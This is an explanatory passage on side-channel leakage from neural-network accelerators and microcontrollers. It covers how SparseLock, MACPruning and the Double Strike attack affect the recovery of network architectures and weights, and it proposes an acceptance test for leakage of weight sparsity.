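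In simulations, Shrivastava and Sarangi could not make HuffDuff work against the design. The attack had narrowed the possible architectures to between 40 and 70, and SparseLock raised the number to about 10⁹⁸ for VGG16, an image network. The protected accelerator was 1.7 times as fast as the unprotected one because its compression was better. With this compression alone, it was 2.5 times as fast, so hiding the sizes reduced the possible speed by about a third. *NeuroPlug* (2024), another defence for memory traffic, also uses the time saved by compression to make dummy transfers.

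These tests checked whether an attacker could recover the architecture, and did not cover weight sparsity. The number of bins probably still gives a rough idea of a layer's sparsity. Compressed weights that take up 600 kilobytes fill about ten bins, whereas a more heavily pruned version at 300 kilobytes would fill about five. SparseLock therefore hides small differences in compressed size and should hide the mask, but an observer might still estimate the fraction of zero weights in a large layer.

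SparseLock does not protect against power measurements. In its threat model, the accelerator is trusted and the attacker watches only the memory and its connections. Even with SparseLock, a chip that skips zeros would finish sooner and use less energy.

### MACPruning and Double Strike

MACPruning is a defence that introduced a new leak. Ding and colleagues designed it as a lower-overhead way to stop attackers from recovering a network's weights through electromagnetic measurements. An image network can often recognise a picture with some pixels missing, so in each run the software skips a random selection of input pixels and the first-layer MACs that use them, without setting any weights to zero.

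The skips misalign the traces, as described earlier, and also change the running sum. If the software processes each pixel half the time, the number of traces needed to recover the jth weight rises by a factor of

4ʲ

The fifth weight therefore takes 1,024 times as many traces as without the defence. Measurements on a microcontroller closely matched the formula.

Skipping pixels at random also makes the network less accurate, so Ding and colleagues trained a map of the most important pixels, which the software never skips. They tested a version that always processed 40% of the pixels and processed the rest half the time. On MobileNetV2, a small image network, this version reduced accuracy by 1.72% and took 0.61% longer to run. Skipping the same share of pixels without the map reduced accuracy by 3.48%.

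Ding and colleagues gave only a theoretical analysis of an attacker who knew about the defence. *Double Strike*, published in January 2026, found that this analysis had overlooked information leaked by the skips themselves. The original code was not public, so the *Double Strike* researchers wrote their own version and ran it on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. Important, less important and skipped pixels each produced a recognisably different pattern in the trace, which the researchers could use to realign the traces.

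The researchers targeted 35 first-layer weights, 25 of which belonged to important pixels. With the defence on, a standard attack using 50,000 traces recovered 3 of the 25. After the researchers used the footprints to realign the same traces, the attack recovered 24. It had also failed to recover the remaining weight with the defence off. The researchers also recovered all ten of the other weights, apparently because the processor leaked some information about each weight during the next operation.

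The experiment was easier than an attack on a real product. The network was tiny, the processor ran at only 7.37 MHz, and the researchers assumed that an attacker working on one weight had already recovered the previous ones. The comparison is still fair because the standard attack had the same advantages.

The footprints came partly from branches in the code, where the processor decides whether to skip a pixel. The researchers argue that removing the branches would not be enough, because an attacker could still compare many runs and find the pixels that the software never skips, as long as skipped and processed operations look different. They inferred this from the design and did not test it.

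The same reasoning applies to hiding zero weights. Suppose software skips every multiplication by a zero weight and, to disguise this, also skips a random half of the other multiplications in each run. The zero weights are skipped every time, but the chance that a particular nonzero weight is skipped 20 times in a row is about one in a million. An observer who can see individual skips would soon know which weights are zero. Replacing each skip with a dummy operation that looks identical to a real multiplication would prevent this, but would lose the time that skipping saves.

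### An acceptance test

The usual leakage test, which Kurian and colleagues used, compares traces recorded with one fixed input to traces recorded with random inputs. It is poorly suited to detecting leakage of weight sparsity because both groups use the same weights. An evaluator can instead keep the inputs the same and compare networks that differ only in which weights are zero.

1. Decide the smallest difference in sparsity that matters. Use a short trial run to measure the noise, calculate the number of traces needed, and write down that number and the pass mark before the main test.
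2. Prepare the pairs of networks in the table below, all with the same architecture and software. Make control copies without exact zeros, as in the experiment proposed earlier.
3. Run the test with the defence switched off. If it doesn't find the leak, it is too weak to say anything about the defence.
4. Switch the defence on and alternate between the networks in random order. Compare mean power, energy per input and running time, as well as the power at each point in the trace.
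5. Repeat everything on a second device. A leak on either one is a failure.
6. Repeat the test after any firmware update, and with pauses between inputs as well as without.

| Pair of networks | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|
| Different overall fractions of zeros | The overall fraction |
| Same overall fraction, divided differently between layers | The fraction in each layer |
| Same fraction in each layer, zeros in different positions | The mask |

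Testing energy and running time matters because the skipping chip in the earlier example would pass a test of mean power alone.

The number of traces needed depends on the test's threshold. The earlier calculation gave 526 traces per network for a difference of 2 milliwatts with 10 milliwatts of noise, but it allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm. A test that checks thousands of points in a trace needs a stricter threshold, so the usual choice is a t-score of 4.5. With 526 traces per network, the same difference would give a t-score of only about 3.2, and the device would probably pass. A 90% chance of exceeding 4.5 requires about 1,670 traces per network. An evaluator who didn't fix the number in advance could get almost any small leak to pass by stopping early.

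Some evaluators may prefer to train a classifier to tell the networks apart. If it succeeds on new traces and a second device, the device leaks some information, and the control copies can show whether zeros are the cause. If it fails, the device may still leak, because the classifier may have had too little data, the meter may have been too slow, or the features may have discarded the useful part of the signal. In the *Double Strike* experiment, the standard attack recovered 12% of the important weights from traces that held enough information to recover 96%.

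A passing result is more useful if the evaluator also reports how large a leak the test could have missed. With 1,670 traces of each network, the measured difference in mean power is uncertain by about ±0.7 milliwatts. If the measured difference is 0.1 milliwatts, the evaluator can report that the true difference is probably below 0.8 milliwatts, which corresponds to about one percentage point of sparsity on the gating chip. That limit applies only to mean power, and an attacker who records 100 times as many traces could detect a difference a tenth as large.
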